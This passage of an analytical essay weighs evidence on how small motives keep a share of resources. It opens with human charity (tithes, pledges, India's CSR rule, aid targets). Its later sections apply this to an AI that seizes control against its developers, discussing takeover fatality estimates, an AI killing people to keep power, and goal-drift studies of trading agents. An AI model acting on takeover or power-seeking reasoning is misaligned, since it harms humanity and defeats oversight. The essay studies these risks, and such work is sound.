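People whose tokens all came from one source gave the other player nearly three times as much of an extra token when it was a windfall as when it was earned, so they treated the two differently. But people with both kinds of token gave very little of either. Neither account was reserved for the other player, and having two seems to have made it easier to keep everything. Dividing money into accounts protects a minor motive only if one of them is set aside for it.

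### When one cause takes money from another

If people have a limited budget for charity, an extra gift to one cause should reduce their gifts to others. Reinstein (2009), in *Does One Contribution Come at the Expense of Another?*, quotes a newspaper story about a couple who had given $4,000 after the 2004 Asian tsunami and about $35,000 to survivors of Hurricane Katrina. The wife said their other donations that year were "history."

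Reinstein looked for the same pattern in data on about 3,500 households from the 2001, 2003 and 2005 interviews of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics. Households that gave more to one kind of charity also tended to give more to others, because generous people and rich people give more to everything. To account for this, he compared each household with its own average and adjusted for changes in income and other factors. In years when a household gave more than usual to health charities, it tended to give less than usual to charities for people in need. Religious and non-religious gifts showed a similar trade-off.

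The trade-off was stronger among households that declared more than $1,000 in donations on their 1998 tax forms. Reinstein suggests that small donors mostly respond to whichever appeal reaches them, while larger donors have a general wish to give that one gift can partly satisfy. But gifts to education and to combined funds, which raise money for several purposes, rose and fell together. A household that began giving to one cause was also more likely to start giving to another than to stop.

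Restaurant spending mostly rose and fell with donations, probably because both depend on how much spare money a household has. If giving to health charities had simply left households with less to spend on everything, restaurant spending should have fallen too. The comparison suggests that charities compete mainly with each other, as they would if people had a mental budget for giving.

But the evidence doesn't establish that they do. A donor whose good feeling depends on her total giving would cut one gift after making another, even if she had never set a limit. Some households may also have changed their minds about which cause mattered most, as Dana did when she moved her $2,000 from the clinic to the food bank. Reinstein has to assume that this kind of switching doesn't explain the pattern.

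If people budget for giving, they don't do so strictly. Under a fixed budget, giving an extra $100 to one cause would mean giving $100 less to others, and virtually no household behaved that way. Among households that gave in all three years, total giving typically changed between surveys by about a third of the household's average donation. Fewer than 2 percent reported the same total every time.

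### Tithing

A tithe is a tenth of a person's income, given to a religious community. The rule comes from the Hebrew Bible, and some churches still teach it. It sets in advance how much to give, so a member who earns more doesn't have to decide whether to give more.

People in much of medieval Europe had to pay tithes by law. Today, enforcement is usually social or religious. Members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, for example, tell their bishop once a year whether they have paid a full tithe, and must pay one to enter the church's temples. The system combines a clear rule, an annual prompt and a penalty that matters to the member.

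A tithe can still shrink if people redefine what counts as income. A member could leave out taxes, gifts, or the rise in the value of her house. Dahl and Ransom surveyed Latter-day Saints about such cases in 1999 and found little sign that people chose definitions that suited their finances (*Does Where You Stand Depend on Where You Sit?*). This is encouraging, although the income people say should count may differ from the income they pay tithes on.

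In principle, a tenth is a minimum, and members can give more. For someone who gives exactly a tenth to all causes together, it would also be a maximum, so any gift to the clinic would reduce the gift to the church. Reinstein found almost no households like this, but so few American households tithe that his result is weak evidence about those that do.

### Promised gifts

A promise to give later separates the decision from the payment, as a budget does. But unless the money is collected automatically, the person has to act a second time, usually with nobody watching. Fosgaard and Soetevent ran field experiments in Denmark on charitable pledges and donations by mobile phone, including the study *I Will Donate Later!*. Many people who promised a gift never sent it.

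Some of these people probably forgot. A standing order would work better for them than a promise, because it keeps paying even when they forget. Others may have promised only to end the conversation, in which case they never had a minor motive for the promise to protect.

### The ten percent pledge

Giving What We Can, an organisation that promotes effective charities, asks people to promise them at least ten percent of their income for life. In Whitfield (2025), *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, a researcher there estimates how many pledgers keep recording donations with the organisation. He fitted this curve to about ten years of records:

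percentage recording a donation = 27.8 + 31.6 × 0.52^*t*

Here *t* is the number of years after the first. The second part of the formula shrinks by 48 percent each year, and the 27.8 percent stays constant.

| Years after the first | Pledgers recording a donation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 28% |

Most pledgers who drop out do so early, and those who remain after about three years look very steady. They record about $8,500 a year on average, with little decline in recent groups. If every pledger recorded that much for 35 years, each would give almost $300,000. Whitfield's model instead projects about $88,000 per pledger.

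The figures count every pledger who recorded a donation, even one below ten percent of income, so they don't show how many people kept their promise in full. Recording is also optional, so someone who records nothing may still be giving. Of 48 such people who answered a survey about 2023, 28 said they had given to highly effective charities. Whitfield suspected that people who had kept their promise were more likely to answer, so he contacted some who hadn't answered. Six told him how much they had given, and all six said zero. Two others said they had given but not how much. He infers that about 40 percent of pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023. Six usable answers are thin evidence, but they make it unlikely that most pledgers who recorded nothing were giving.

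Some records also overstate giving. A pledger could report a monthly donation once, and the system would keep counting it after she stopped giving. Correcting this could lower the recorded lifetime total by 20 percent or more.

Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, published in June 2026, concludes that people drop out faster than the earlier report estimated, but that those who stay give more over time. People who took a temporary trial pledge before the lifetime one were much more likely to keep giving. The trial may have built a habit or filtered out people who would have quit anyway.

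Only a public promise and some encouragement hold people to the pledge. Many of those who gave nothing in 2023 said they had no income or planned to give later, so changed circumstances explain part of the decline. Ten percent is formally a minimum. It doesn't seem to cap what people who stay give, since that amount grows, although their incomes may be growing too.

None of this shows what the same people would have given without a pledge. Based on pledgers' own guesses, Whitfield attributes about a third of their donations to the organisation's influence. If that is right, the pledge raised their giving substantially, but they would have given most of the money anyway.

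### The Giving Pledge

Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates founded the Giving Pledge, a much larger commitment, in 2010. According to its *Fact Sheet* (2026), more than 250 of the world's richest philanthropists have promised to give most of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. They choose the causes and the pace.

Buffett promised to give more than 99 percent of his wealth to philanthropy. He wrote in *My Philanthropic Pledge* (2010) that keeping the promise would not deprive his family of anything they needed or wanted. His case is close to that of the surgeon who spends $196,000 on her career and gives away the rest, so the pledge mainly determines when charities receive the money.

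The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank that wants higher taxes on wealth, studied the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed the Giving Pledge in its first year. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025) estimates that they have given $206 billion, 80 percent of it to private foundations. The institute measures progress by dividing a signer's gifts by the sum of those gifts and the signer's remaining fortune. By this measure, Laura and John Arnold are the only living couple to have given more than half, with $4.76 billion given and $2.93 billion left.

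Thirty-two of the original signers are still billionaires, worth $908 billion together. They would have to give another $367 billion for each of them to have given away half their wealth, which implies that as a group they have given about 16 percent so far.

Their fortunes grew by 283 percent between 2010 and 2025, about 9 percent a year net of their gifts. Growth like this can make large gifts look small. Suppose a signer starts with $10 billion, gives away 3 percent each year, and earns 12 percent on the rest. After fifteen years she has given $8.6 billion, nearly as much as she had when she signed, but she still has almost $35 billion, so by the institute's measure she has given only 20 percent.

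The 283 percent figure also leaves out some of the most generous signers. Seven of the original 57 are no longer billionaires, largely because of their giving, so the remaining fortunes are partly those of people who gave less or whose investments did better. A spokesperson for the pledge objected in Fortune (2025) that the report uses incomplete data and excludes gifts to foundations. The $206 billion does include those gifts, but the data may well be incomplete in other ways.

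A living signer who has given 16 percent hasn't broken her promise, since she can keep it in her will. Signers who have died are a better test of whether people keep the pledge. The institute counts 22 American signers who have died, including some who joined after 2010, and 8 of them had given at least half of their wealth. Executors are still settling some of the estates, so the count of 8 could rise.

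Signing the Giving Pledge is also a poor guide to how much a person gives. According to Forbes estimates reported in Fortune (2026), Buffett had given 30 percent of his wealth, while George Soros, who never signed, had given 76 percent.

Only reputational pressure enforces the Giving Pledge, and that pressure can weaken. The investor Peter Thiel has been urging signers to withdraw, according to Angelo (2026), in *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon the Giving Pledge*. Cowen (2026), in *Good Riddance to the 'Giving Pledge'*, writes that some signers have withdrawn and that only a handful of people joined in 2024 and 2025. If signers gave partly because their peers admired giving, they have less reason to continue when their peers mock the pledge.

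The pledged half is meant as a minimum, but most signers have given so much less that it hardly constrains them yet. The foundations they set up face a firmer minimum, because they must spend 5 percent of their assets each year. In 2023, the 44 foundations of living original signers paid out a median of 9.2 percent, so most of them did not treat the legal minimum as a maximum.

### India's two percent rule

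India's Companies Act of 2013 requires any company above certain thresholds for size or profit to spend at least two percent of its average profit over the previous three years on social causes such as education and health. At first, a company that spent less only had to explain why. Since 2021, it must put the unspent money into a special account or a government fund, or pay a penalty.

Dharmapala and Khanna (2018), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, compared companies before and after the rule took effect. Those that had been spending less than two percent increased their spending. Large companies that had been spending more reduced theirs, so the required minimum also acted as something like a ceiling for them.

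A required percentage can lower total spending if companies that were spending more cut back to it. Suppose one company spends 1 percent of its profit on social causes and another with the same profit spends 4 percent. If both move to 2 percent, their combined spending falls by a fifth, although both now comply. In India, more companies started below 2 percent than above it, and the law raised social spending overall.

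The companies that cut back may have been using their generosity to stand out, which is harder once every large company has to spend. Or managers may have taken two percent as the normal amount. Some of the drop might have happened without the law, because a company that spends unusually heavily in one year tends to spend less later. Companies are also only loosely comparable to a person with a minor motive, since much of their social spending may be advertising. Still, people who already give more than a rule demands might respond the same way. A surgeon who gave four percent might feel justified in giving two if everyone she respected treated two as enough.

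### The aid target

In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly asked each rich country to make its best efforts to give at least 0.7 percent of its national income in development aid by the middle of the decade. Most accepted the target, although the United States never committed to it, and rich countries as a group have never reached it. The table gives approximate figures for the members of the main donors' committee at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

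| Year | Aid as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.54% |
| 1970 | 0.33% |
| 1980 | 0.35% |
| 1990 | 0.33% |
| 2000 | 0.22% |
| 2010 | 0.31% |
| 2020 | 0.33% |
| 2023 | 0.37% |
| 2024 | 0.33% |

These countries gave a larger share in 1961, before the target existed, than in any later year in the table. The share fell sharply in the 1990s, when the end of the Cold War removed one reason for giving aid and many governments were cutting their deficits. It later recovered, and the war in Ukraine helped push it up after 2022. Aid fell 7.1 percent in 2024 after adjusting for inflation, to about $212 billion, according to the OECD's preliminary count. In June 2025 the OECD projected a further drop of 9 to 17 percent that year, after several of the largest donors announced cuts.

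The target may have kept the share from falling further, but we can't tell from the totals. It clearly didn't work as a minimum for the group, though a few countries treated it as one. In 2024, Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden all gave more than 0.7 percent. The only general enforcement is publicity, since the OECD publishes each country's figure every year.

In 2013 Britain reached the target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on aid, and in 2015 it strengthened that commitment by writing the target into law. For several years it gave almost exactly that share. When the pandemic reduced national income in 2020, the government cut planned aid by £2.9 billion to stay close to 0.7 percent, so the target acted as a maximum as well as a minimum. The next year the government lowered the share to 0.5 percent, and in 2025 it announced a further cut to 0.3 percent by 2027 to pay for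 defence. The law did not prevent these cuts, because it only requires a minister to explain to Parliament why the government missed the target.

The money can go to different people even when the percentage stays the same. International rules let a country count some of the cost of supporting refugees at home as aid. In 2022 Britain spent about 29 percent of its aid this way, so people in poor countries received considerably less than the 0.5 percent suggests.

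## Whether a weak caring value in an AI would get a stable share

Suppose an AI has taken control of the world's resources against its developers' wishes. Its dominant goals have nothing to do with people, but it would slightly prefer that they stay alive. If it builds factories and power stations as fast as it can, the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Would it build a little more slowly so that people could survive?

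People often rely on others, such as a bishop, a government or friends who remember a promise, to enforce the rules that protect their minor motives. An AI with no rivals would have nobody to hold it to such a rule, so its concern for people would have to protect their share by itself.

### The argument from human kindness

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for some optimism in comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano uses "kindness" to mean caring about what existing weak creatures want, and measures it by the fraction of resources an agent would spend on them. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources protecting such creatures' preferences. He understood Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky to be about 90 percent confident that an AI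 would spend less than a trillionth. If so, they were very confident that AI would be at least a million times less kind than humanity, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed.

Christiano gives several reasons why an AI might care about people at least a little. A tiny amount of kindness takes almost none of an agent's resources, so evolution and training select only weakly against it. An agent with many varied motives is also more likely to have a kind one. And developers train AI systems to imitate people, who are somewhat kind, and to behave in ways people like.

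Yudkowsky listed features of human history that could explain our kindness, such as our need to trade favours and our habit of understanding others by imagining ourselves in their place. He thought an AI was very unlikely to share that history. Christiano replied that if many separate causes each add a little kindness, a different kind of mind will probably have some of its own. The counterargument he found most persuasive was that evolution shaped people while they were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more capable. He agreed that enough training on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap would remove it.

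His claim about humanity is easy to believe. The world produces roughly $110 trillion of goods and services a year, and a millionth of that is $110 million, which is less than people spend on animal charities. But the claim is about a group, and it could hold even if most people spent nothing, as could a steady national rate of giving. An AI that resembled one person picked at random might therefore spend nothing. The argument works better for an AI with many partial motives, as in shard theory, because its decisions might resemble those of a group.

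Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 percent. Soares accepted that if an AI used even a trillionth of its resources to satisfy people's preferences in exactly the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. They disagreed mainly about how likely an AI is to care in the right way.

### What keeping people alive would cost

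In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Over the long run, he expects keeping them alive to use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs might use only a trillionth, though he counts this as death for anyone who would not have agreed to it.

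The loss is this small only for a patient AI. If an AI valued everything one percent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of what it hoped to gain by about 0.08 percent, which is more than 800,000 times a billionth. Greenblatt lists impatience as one reason a small motive might not be enough. Another is a race between several AIs that can't coordinate, in which any AI that slowed down to protect people would lose a large part of its resources to the others.

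His third reason is that an AI might never get around to it. He writes that people and organisations almost never do a good job on extremely small priorities that need few resources and have little to do with the rest of their work. But he thinks an AI that was already reorganising the whole planet might be better placed to handle them.

| Greenblatt's estimate, given an AI takeover | |
|---|---|
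| The AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive | 85% |
| Something stops a small motive from being enough | 20% |
| The motive is there and is enough | about 70% |
| The AI has a large motive, worth over a thousandth of its resources | 30% |
| Humans go extinct | 25% |
| Average fraction of people who die | 50% |

The third row follows from the first two, since 80 percent of 85 percent is 68 percent. That figure is quite sensitive to the second row. If small motives failed half the time, the chance would drop to about 43 percent, and if they failed four times out of five, it would drop to 17 percent.

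The 85 percent also includes cases in which the AI protects people because someone else would reward it, such as an alien civilisation it expects to meet. An AI that does this is seeking a reward, like a donor who gives to impress the hospital board, rather than acting on a minor motive to care about people. Greenblatt doesn't say how much of the 85 percent comes from AIs that care about people for their own sake.

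Extinction is still fairly likely in the table because industrial expansion is only one danger. An AI might also kill people to win or keep power, and Greenblatt thinks an extremely small motive would do little to prevent that. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, considers this danger more serious. He expects people to fight back when they realise what is happening, and the AI then either to lose early or to exterminate them as a threat. He thinks an AI would need a "Goldilocks-level" preference to care enough to take power without killing, but too little to mind killing billions by accident afterwards. If an AI takes over, he expects about 89 percent of people to die.

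### A billionth of an income

A billionth of an $80,000 income is $0.00008, or less than a hundredth of a cent. Nobody can give that little to charity.

| Fraction | Of an $80,000 income | Of an eighty-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Two percent | $1,600 | 1.6 years |
| One ten-thousandth | $8 | 3 days |
| One millionth | 8 cents | 42 minutes |
| One billionth | $0.00008 | 2.5 seconds |
| One trillionth | $0.00000008 | 0.0025 seconds |

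Two percent is twenty million times as large as a billionth. Even the Danish donor who gave 50 kroner out of an income of 500,000 gave a ten-thousandth, which is a hundred thousand times as large as a billionth.

This gap could be reassuring. An AI could give people a share ten million times smaller than the share Americans give to charity and still give more than the billionth Greenblatt thinks they need. Its share could therefore fall a long way as its resources grew without dropping below that level.

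But the evidence about people comes from motives strong enough to produce a visible gift. We can learn very little from it about motives a million times weaker, because people don't seem to act on those at all. If the surgeon cared about something only enough to spend a billionth of her income on it, she would spend a fiftieth of a cent a year. It would take fifty years to add up to one cent, and the time she spent deciding where to send it would be worth more than the cent.

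That difficulty should matter less to an AI. The effort of making a decision doesn't grow in proportion to wealth, so a billionth of a large enough fortune is worth some thought. For someone with $1 trillion, it is $1,000, and for an AI with a billion galaxies, it is one galaxy. An AI would be less likely to overlook such a large amount, but it would also have a stronger reason to use it for something else.

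### Peaches and apples

A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that a weak value may not get a proportionate share of resources. If the commenter values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05, he will just buy peaches, rather than buy apples one percent of the time or fill one percent of his pantry with them. Even if he likes some variety, apples may be only his tenth favourite fruit, and he might be satisfied with the first five. Similarly, an AI that slightly valued the Earth might value another galaxy more, since a galaxy contains something like a hundred billion stars.

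The commenter is describing a corner solution, the choice an agent with linear preferences makes. In his view, small motives get nothing by default, and Greenblatt needs an extra assumption, such as a strong taste for variety, to show that they would get anything.

Greenblatt replied that by a small motive he meant an AI caring enough to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. If an AI would prefer the Earth to survive but would rather have a galaxy, he would call that a slight preference, and he agrees that people would get nothing from it. He expects at least some AIs to care enough that they would still give up a billionth after discovering how rich they were. For example, he says even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by their total consequences, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

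This answers the objection by defining the motive in terms of the share it receives, which makes the 85 percent harder to justify. One would need evidence that an AI's preferences turn a positive weight on human survival into a large enough share. The commenter thought the kind of concern Greenblatt describes was a reasonable description of people but a poor fit for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for reaching its goals.

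Another commenter compared Greenblatt's view to human scope insensitivity, the tendency to care about a problem roughly as much when it has two thousand victims as when it has two hundred thousand. He argued that a superintelligence would be unlikely to have this trait because ignoring quantities would make it much worse at other things. Greenblatt answered that an AI's preferences could be quite unlike ours and still not rise in proportion to the number of galaxies it controlled. Such preferences would not require the AI to ignore quantities, since it could count galaxies accurately and still gain little from the last one.

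Under the CES formula, a motive's share of an agent's resources depends heavily on σ. The table gives the highest σ at which a motive still receives a billionth or a trillionth of those resources.

| Weight on keeping people alive | Highest σ for a billionth | Highest σ for a trillionth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.001 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| One millionth | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| One billionth | 1.0 | 1.3 |

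Most estimates of σ for charitable giving are below 2. If an AI's σ were similar, a weight of 0.001 would be more than enough, and a weight of a millionth might be. With linear preferences, σ is infinite and no weight in the table would be enough at equal prices. The estimates come from people choosing between charity and their own spending, and nobody knows what σ would be for an AI choosing between people and galaxies.

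The formula also assumes that an agent can spend as little as it likes. A donor who gives half as much still pays for some treatment, but an AI that slowed down half as much as necessary might save nobody.

### Bernard Arnault's $77

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) compares a superintelligence to the billionaire Bernard Arnault. Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky as seen from the Sun, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy if it left a gap for sunlight to reach us. The same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and he will not send you that much just because he can afford it.

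Yudkowsky says his analogy is meant to refute only the argument that AIs will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive biscuit if he wanted one, but the size of his fortune doesn't give him a reason to want it. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that very rich people give money away, even if many give a small share of their wealth.

We can therefore learn little from the comparison about an AI that does care slightly about people. It would be a closer match if Arnault had a faint wish for something that cost $77. He might never think of it, like the shoppers who gave only if a bell ringer stood at the door they used. People could keep reminding an AI that they wanted to live, but an AI in control could decide whether to receive the reminders.

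Yudkowsky also points out that random spending wouldn't help. At $77 each, Arnault could pay for only about 2.2 billion things, and there are far more possible things than that. So even an AI that supported billions of small causes might not support people. Something particular about its training would have to make people one of those causes, and Christiano suggests that imitation could do this.

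Yudkowsky's post also considers an AI whose preferences have a hundred parts. He argues that at least one part could probably always gain a little from more energy, and that this is enough to make the AI want to collect all the sunlight. This resembles the case of the surgeon whose career goals could be satisfied, and who gave nearly all of a large fortune to charity. In an AI, the part that can always use more energy might be a preference for something pointless, and nearly all the AI's resources would go to it as the AI grew.

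The satiable parts might still get what they need, as that surgeon's career did. If keeping people alive took a fixed amount of resources, an AI could supply it from a shrinking share of its total. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs about 800 billion watts, or roughly two quadrillionths of the Sun's output.

Greenblatt estimates, however, that most of what an AI would give up to save humanity comes from the delay. By slowing down for a month, the AI would lose a fraction of everything it will ever have, so the loss grows in proportion to its future wealth. An AI willing to give up one star to save humanity would accept the delay if it expected to control a million stars, but might refuse if it expected to control a billion galaxies. If so, the AI has to be willing to give up a stable share of its resources as they grow, because a fixed amount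 will not be enough.

### Care aimed at something else

Soares also doubted that people have the kind of kindness Christiano described. He said he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if he could instead spend it on helping the fish grow into creatures who understood friendship. He cares about fish, but a fish that wants to be left alone may not like being changed in this way.

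Yudkowsky and Soares develop this objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might want to change us in some ways first, just as many people who want to preserve wildlife might, given enough power, remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive.

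The supplement describes several AIs that care a little about "free people getting what they want" and still produce terrible results. One grants every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity to be destroyed. Another counts nearly all living things as people and builds a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous animals. A third holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to argue that giving an AI some humanlike values is very different from giving it all of our values at a low weight. They don't predict any of these specific outcomes.

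As with the surgeon's two percent, the share could stay the same while the original recipients lost nearly all of it. Suppose an AI cares equally about people as they are and about an edited version of them that takes half the resources to keep. With CES preferences and a σ of 10 between the two, people as they are would get about 0.2 percent of the resources the AI devotes to both. The AI would have to devote more than five hundred billionths of its resources to the two combined for people as they are to receive one billionth.

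Christiano replied that ordinary kindness usually includes a check against this sort of mistake. Someone trying to help a creature will normally try something else if she sees that it hates what she is doing. It is enough for her to notice that the creature doesn't want to die, and she can do that without a complete theory of what it would want if it were wiser. He thought some utilitarians might "help" people in a way that most of the people being helped would find as bad as murder, but that this would be unusual.

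Soares answered that the creatures might agree to each step and still end up somewhere they would never have chosen. Christiano said that was a much higher standard than the one they were discussing, which was whether the outcome would be as bad as death. The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that an AI would keep people and distort them instead of killing them, and he gave this at least a one in a thousand chance.

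In the same discussion, Oliver Habryka doubted that concern for existing creatures would survive careful reflection. An AI might decide that creating beings it considered better was kinder than looking after existing ones. Christiano doubted that people would give up 99 percent of their kindness to existing creatures if they thought about it for longer. Neither could point to an example, because nobody has had that much time to think or that much power to act on their conclusions.

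The objection seems to give more reason to doubt that people would have a good future than to doubt that they would survive, because more ways of caring about people would leave them unhappy than would leave them dead. But an AI could reserve a stable share of its resources for "humans" and use it for something that no living person would recognise as help.

### Whether the concern would last

A human donor can miss a year and start again, but an AI that stopped protecting people for a year could not make up for it the next. The share it gives to protecting people would therefore have to be much more stable over time than any donor's giving.

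An AI might also change itself or build successors. The supplement says that even if an early AI picked up a small concern for people, that concern probably wouldn't survive once the AI began to reflect on itself and make changes. Even with a 99 percent chance of surviving each new version, the concern would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred versions.

On the other hand, an AI that cares about people has some reason to build successors that care about them too. Someone who is fond of her garden doesn't usually leave it to a person who will pave it over. If kindness uses only a billionth of an AI's resources, a kind AI would grow almost as fast as an unkind one, so competition would take a very long time to remove the kind ones. This reply fails if the AIs are racing so fast that a month's delay decides who wins.

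### Goal drift in a simulated hedge fund

Some researchers have begun to measure how AI systems divide resources between competing aims. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) had language models manage money in a simulated stock market. They gave each model one goal, either to make a profit or to reduce emissions, and then pressured it to pursue the other. All the models drifted from their assigned goal to some extent, but they drifted much less when the instructions told them to pursue only that goal.

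Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored drift as:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

If a model invests its whole budget, its score is the share that goes to the competing aim. A fund with $990,000 in profitable stocks and $10,000 in low-emission stocks would score 0.01.

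Under pressure from news, market data and messages from stakeholders, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at zero over thirty steps, apart from minor fluctuations. In another test, the researchers gave models the goal of making a profit, then after fifteen steps rewrote their original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Some models switched completely and others kept completely to the old goal, but a mixture of both was "exceedingly rare."

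The models' corner solutions don't show that an AI would give its own minor motives no share. The emissions goal was an instruction, and the researchers had told the models to spend the entire budget on one goal. Similarly, if a hospital told the surgeon to spend a grant only on operating equipment, and she bought no malaria treatment with it, we would learn that she follows instructions but not how she spends her own salary.

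In another part of the study, a small share survived by default. Menon and colleagues had models take over a fund from GPT-4o-mini, which had failed to switch fully from an emissions goal to a profit goal. In the longest version, most of the newer models correctly identified the profit goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within ten steps. The leftover share was apparently due to inertia, so it isn't evidence that the models cared about emissions.

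These experiments also can't detect the tiny shares in the argument about AI. Each trading experiment used ten runs of thirty steps, which gave about 300 decisions per model. Even if all 300 had been independent and had followed the goal, we couldn't rule out that the model abandons the goal in up to about one percent of decisions, which is ten million times as large as a billionth.

### A language model in the dictator game

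The dictator game at least gives a model the chance to share. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, divide 100 units of money with an anonymous player. They changed one word in the instructions to make the model play a generous or a selfish character, and also ran a version with no character.

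| Player | Average share given |
|---|---|
| Llama, generous character | 49.1% |
| Llama, no character | 46.4% |
| People, in Engel's meta-study | about 28% |
| Llama, selfish character | 22.1% |

When given no character, the model gave much more than people do, and nearly as much as when it played a generous character. Even as a selfish character, it gave over a fifth. But a one-word change cut the share by more than half, a bigger effect than most experimenters get from people by altering the setting. The share seems to depend more on which character the model is playing than on a fixed concern for the other player.

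The researchers then looked for the source of the difference inside the model, using a tool that separates its internal activity into simpler features. They picked the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish versions. Copying the activity of some of these from the selfish version into the generous one lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, although the instructions still described a generous player. Copying a random set from the rest of the 2,048 lowered it by only 0.6 points.

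Adjusting the same features also changed the model's behaviour in other games. In one, an investor decides how much money to give another player, who may return some of it. The model normally invested 16.4 percent of its money, and the researchers could raise that to 43.2 percent or lower it to 2.8 percent. The adjustment hardly changed its answers to three reasoning problems that also required a number, so it wasn't simply making every number larger or smaller.

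This is better evidence of a general disposition than a single game would be, and researchers can't easily get it from people. It also shows how easily someone with access to a model can change that disposition. If a developer, or the AI itself, can raise or lower the AI's generosity this way, the share it gives today is a poor guide to the share it will give next year.

The game has the same limits for a model as for people, and some new ones. The money wasn't real, and the model had no use for it. It had no dominant goal that required the other 53.6 units. Its training data also included a large amount of human writing, in which an even split is a common way to be fair. And if it gave in whole units, the smallest amount it could give, other than nothing, was one percent of the total.

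### Whether a model's preferences are consistent

A weight is only useful for predicting behaviour if it stays roughly the same from one decision to the next. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested this by asking twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. Each model had to answer with a single letter, so it couldn't reason first.

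The models ranked the investments consistently. They avoided options that were worse in every way, and if they preferred A to B and B to C, they preferred A to C. All twelve were risk-averse, though to different degrees. But the strength of a preference could change when the researchers listed the same options in a different order, or added a third option that no sensible investor would choose. The ranking usually stayed the same unless the model was nearly indifferent between the options.

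For a minor motive, the strength of a preference matters as much as how it ranks the options. An AI could consistently prefer a world with people to the same world without them, yet be willing to give up anywhere from a millionth to a trillionth of its resources for them, depending on how the choice is described. The study didn't include any choices about helping people, so its results only suggest this possibility.

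The study's account of how models choose also shows another way for a weaker option to get a share. A language model gives each possible answer a score, then picks at random with odds that depend on the scores. For two options:

odds of choosing the higher-scoring option = exp(difference in scores / temperature)

A model's temperature setting controls how random its choices are. If a model picks the weaker option 1 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, it picks that option about 9 percent of the time at a temperature of 2 and only about 0.01 percent of the time at 0.5. These percentages follow the CES share formula, with 1/temperature in place of σ. As the temperature approaches zero, the weaker option's share also approaches zero.

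A share that comes from randomness gives little protection when a plan has many steps. The commenter who wrote about peaches made this point with a similar model. Suppose an AI would choose to preserve the Earth one time in a hundred when asked for a quick answer. If preserving the Earth took five separate decisions, each with the same one percent chance, it would happen once in ten billion attempts. The AI's quick answers could therefore make its concern for people look much more effective than it would be in practice.

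Buchanan and Foster also trained one model to have a particular attitude to risk, and its choices then closely matched the target. So developers can deliberately set at least one kind of economic preference, and might be able to do the same with a concern for people. But the researchers checked the result on investment menus like those in the rest of the study. They didn't test whether the preference would last if the model controlled real money for years or could retrain itself.
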